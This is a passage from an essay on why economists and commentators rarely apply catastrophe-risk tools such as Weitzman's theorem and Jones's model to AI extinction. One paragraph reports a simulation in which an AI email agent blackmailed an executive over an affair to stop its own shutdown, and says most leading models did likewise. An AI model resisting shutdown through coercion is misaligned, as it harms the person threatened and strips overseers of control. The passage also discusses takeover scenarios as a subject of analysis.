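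If people survived but an AI taxed them forever, or enslaved them, which Thompson also considers, that would still be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction. The difference matters a great deal for calculations that put a monetary value on deaths, such as Jones's, and Thompson's argument is a reason to lower those estimates.

Gans's *I think we will be ok*, a reply to Jones's paper on safety spending, makes a simpler argument. AI is too valuable to people for them to slow it down, so they have no reason to threaten it, and a superintelligence that nobody threatens has no need to kill anyone. This answers only the fear that AI would kill in self-defence, and not Thompson's example, in which the AI fears nobody but still wants the zinc.

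The value of AI in general does not protect any particular system either. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model, working as a company's email agent, learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the same scenario, most other leading models chose blackmail most of the time. The choice was contrived, but the test shows how a useful system can come into conflict with the person who controls it. Gans thinks the more pressing danger is people who misuse AI, a danger that does not depend on the AI's goals.

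The calculation should therefore include arguments about incentives. Ord estimates the risk at 20% if human-level AI arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that incentives would protect people, and that Ord is right otherwise, should use a risk of 5%. That is still about equal to Jones's cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2.

### The fat-tail argument has a name for proving too much

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, gave an early popular account of the quarrel over Weitzman's dismal theorem in *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*. He sides with Nordhaus and repeats his asteroid example, in which the theorem implies spending $10 trillion against a minute risk. Bailey also quotes Nordhaus's list of other possible ends of civilisation, which includes runaway computer systems, alien invaders and "enslavement by advanced robots". Nordhaus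 says anyone who took them all seriously would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Bailey adds that people who reasoned this way about their own lives would never get out of bed, for fear of slipping in the shower.

The objection succeeds almost only against the theorem when losses have no cap. The figures from Jones and from Shulman and Thornley are large because they start from probabilities of 1% or more.

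Bailey's better argument is that people could see a climate disaster coming and change course. To produce a catastrophe in his DICE model, which he defined as a fall of at least half in consumption per person, Nordhaus had to assume together a climate sensitivity of 10°C, severe damage starting at 3°C of warming, and no action to prevent the disaster. Even with the first two assumptions, humanity had 80 years to avoid it by cutting emissions to zero. Anyone who rejects Weitzman on these grounds has to ask whether AI would leave as much time, and the takeoff that Gan studies lasts 18 months in all. Bailey concedes that a strangelet disaster would allow no learning either, and notes that physicists run their experiments anyway. But physicists put upper limits on that risk of one in hundreds of millions, and nobody has produced a comparable limit for AI.

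He ends by asking why nobody has analysed the fat tail of bad government policy. The question is fair, and it applies to rules on AI. Answering it requires estimating that risk as well, as Cowen invites people to do when he makes the comparison with a world without AI.

There is little sign that the theorem's reputation explains why commentators seldom use these tools on AI. None of the commentators in the sample rejects a calculation about AI by pointing to Weitzman. If the theorem's reputation has an effect, it is probably through a broader suspicion of arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, a suspicion expressed in the objection called Pascal's mugging.

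### Most models of AI contain no event in which people die

A columnist who asks economists what AI will do will find research on growth, labour markets, inequality and policy, the topics covered in the review by Karger and colleagues. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Other estimates run from 0.25 to 1.3 points. At the high end, Anton Korinek models a world in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. These growth rates differ by a factor of more than 200, but all of this work describes output and incomes in an economy that survives.

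The usual measures, such as income per person, can make a disaster look mild or even like an improvement. A common textbook formula sets output equal to capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3). Suppose a plague designed with AI kills a third of the population, as Leigh says the Black Death did in Europe, and leaves the machines and buildings intact. Total output falls by 24%, less than the population does, so output per person rises by 14%.

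Forecast ranges can also leave out catastrophe. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' 80% range for annual American growth in 2050 is 1% to 7%. An 80% range usually excludes the lowest tenth of possibilities, so an economist could give extinction a 5% chance and still honestly report that range.

One reason may be the vocabulary of economics, as the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. He begins with "labor" and "capital", which economists usually use to mean people and their equipment. An AI that can do any job fits neither category, and economists who model it as better equipment will tend to assume that somebody is still there to use it. The deliberately rude title overstates the case, since Jones and Weitzman reached alarming results with ordinary economics.

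This explanation has the strongest evidence, and it accounts for many columns that cover only jobs and growth. It does not justify leaving out extinction risk, since adding that risk to a growth model takes only one extra term, the hazard rate.

### The tools belong to other specialists

The people whom journalists and pollsters ask about AI mostly come from outside the fields that produced these tools. Weitzman and Nordhaus worked on climate, Jones is a growth economist, and the value of a statistical life came from studies of risky jobs and is mainly used by regulators. The Forecasting Research Institute chose economists who study AI or technological change, along with prominent economists from the wider profession. Even a specialist in disasters may be asked about something else. Nordhaus is on the Kent Clark Center's panel, but its poll asked him about growth.

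Journals have not helped these tools spread. Editors rejected Growiec and Prettner's paper seven times without sending it to referees. When one journal did send it out, a referee objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. That is true of every estimate of extinction risk from AI, so no paper on the subject could meet this standard. The objection would be fair if the conclusions depended on an exact probability, but the paper's central question is how high a risk would be tolerable.

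Unfamiliarity cannot explain why the best-known commentators seldom use these tools. Cowen mentioned a study that appears to be Jones's, Smith recommends Jones to everyone, and Pethokoukis wrote about two of the models at length. Leigh's explanation in the Australian Treasury lecture fits them better. He says the standard tools suit small changes, risks that people can price, and outcomes within a familiar range, and that economists are less comfortable when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. That discomfort is reasonable, but it doesn't justify relying on a guess without stating it.

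### Readers, and what a writer can check

A columnist who forecasts next year's unemployment will soon know whether the forecast was right, but one who gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 will not. For the economists' survey, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise wanted precise predictions that events could prove wrong, so that it could later see whose forecasts were best. Preferring predictions that can be checked is a sensible way to judge forecasters but a poor way to choose insurance, which can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

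Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) is evidence that readers are interested in more than near-term claims. It describes an online panic in September, after a researcher's post about resigning from Anthropic led millions of people to discover that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The public was plainly interested in these probabilities, but it took a dramatic event to reveal this, and an alarming percentage is much easier to pass on than an estimate of what it would be worth to lower it.

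A more telling test is whether writers apply the same standard to different dangers. Bailey does, rejecting Weitzman's reasoning for climate and counting runaway computers among the absurd things he says it would make us fear. Leigh is also consistent, but he takes the dangers seriously. He uses one formula for engineered pandemics and AI, in which the risk rises with dangerous capabilities and falls with defences.

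Pethokoukis is less even-handed. He sets aside the models of AI risk because their assumptions cannot be proved, but he counts pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to solve as a reason to go ahead. The probabilities of some of those dangers are as uncertain as the probability of an AI catastrophe, and it is just as uncertain whether AI would reduce them. He justifies the difference with Andreessen's claim that a machine has no wants of its own, but a person could still use one to make a pathogen.

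Cowen's stated reason is that warnings about AI lack the peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change. Demanding this research from economists is partly circular, because journals that reject papers on AI risk keep the peer-reviewed literature small. Other priors, such as trust in competition and distrust of regulators, also discourage commentators from using these tools. Those priors led the economist John Cochrane to reply to the July statement that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", as Axios reports.

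A writer could also insist on a record of past harm before paying for protection. In his lecture, Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all. Under a rule based on past harm, engineered pandemics would deserve almost no money, yet many people who doubt the danger from AI would pay for vaccines and for monitoring of new diseases. They accept that new tools can make the past a poor guide in biology. To reject the same reasoning for AI, they would need to show that the past is a better guide for AI than for biology.
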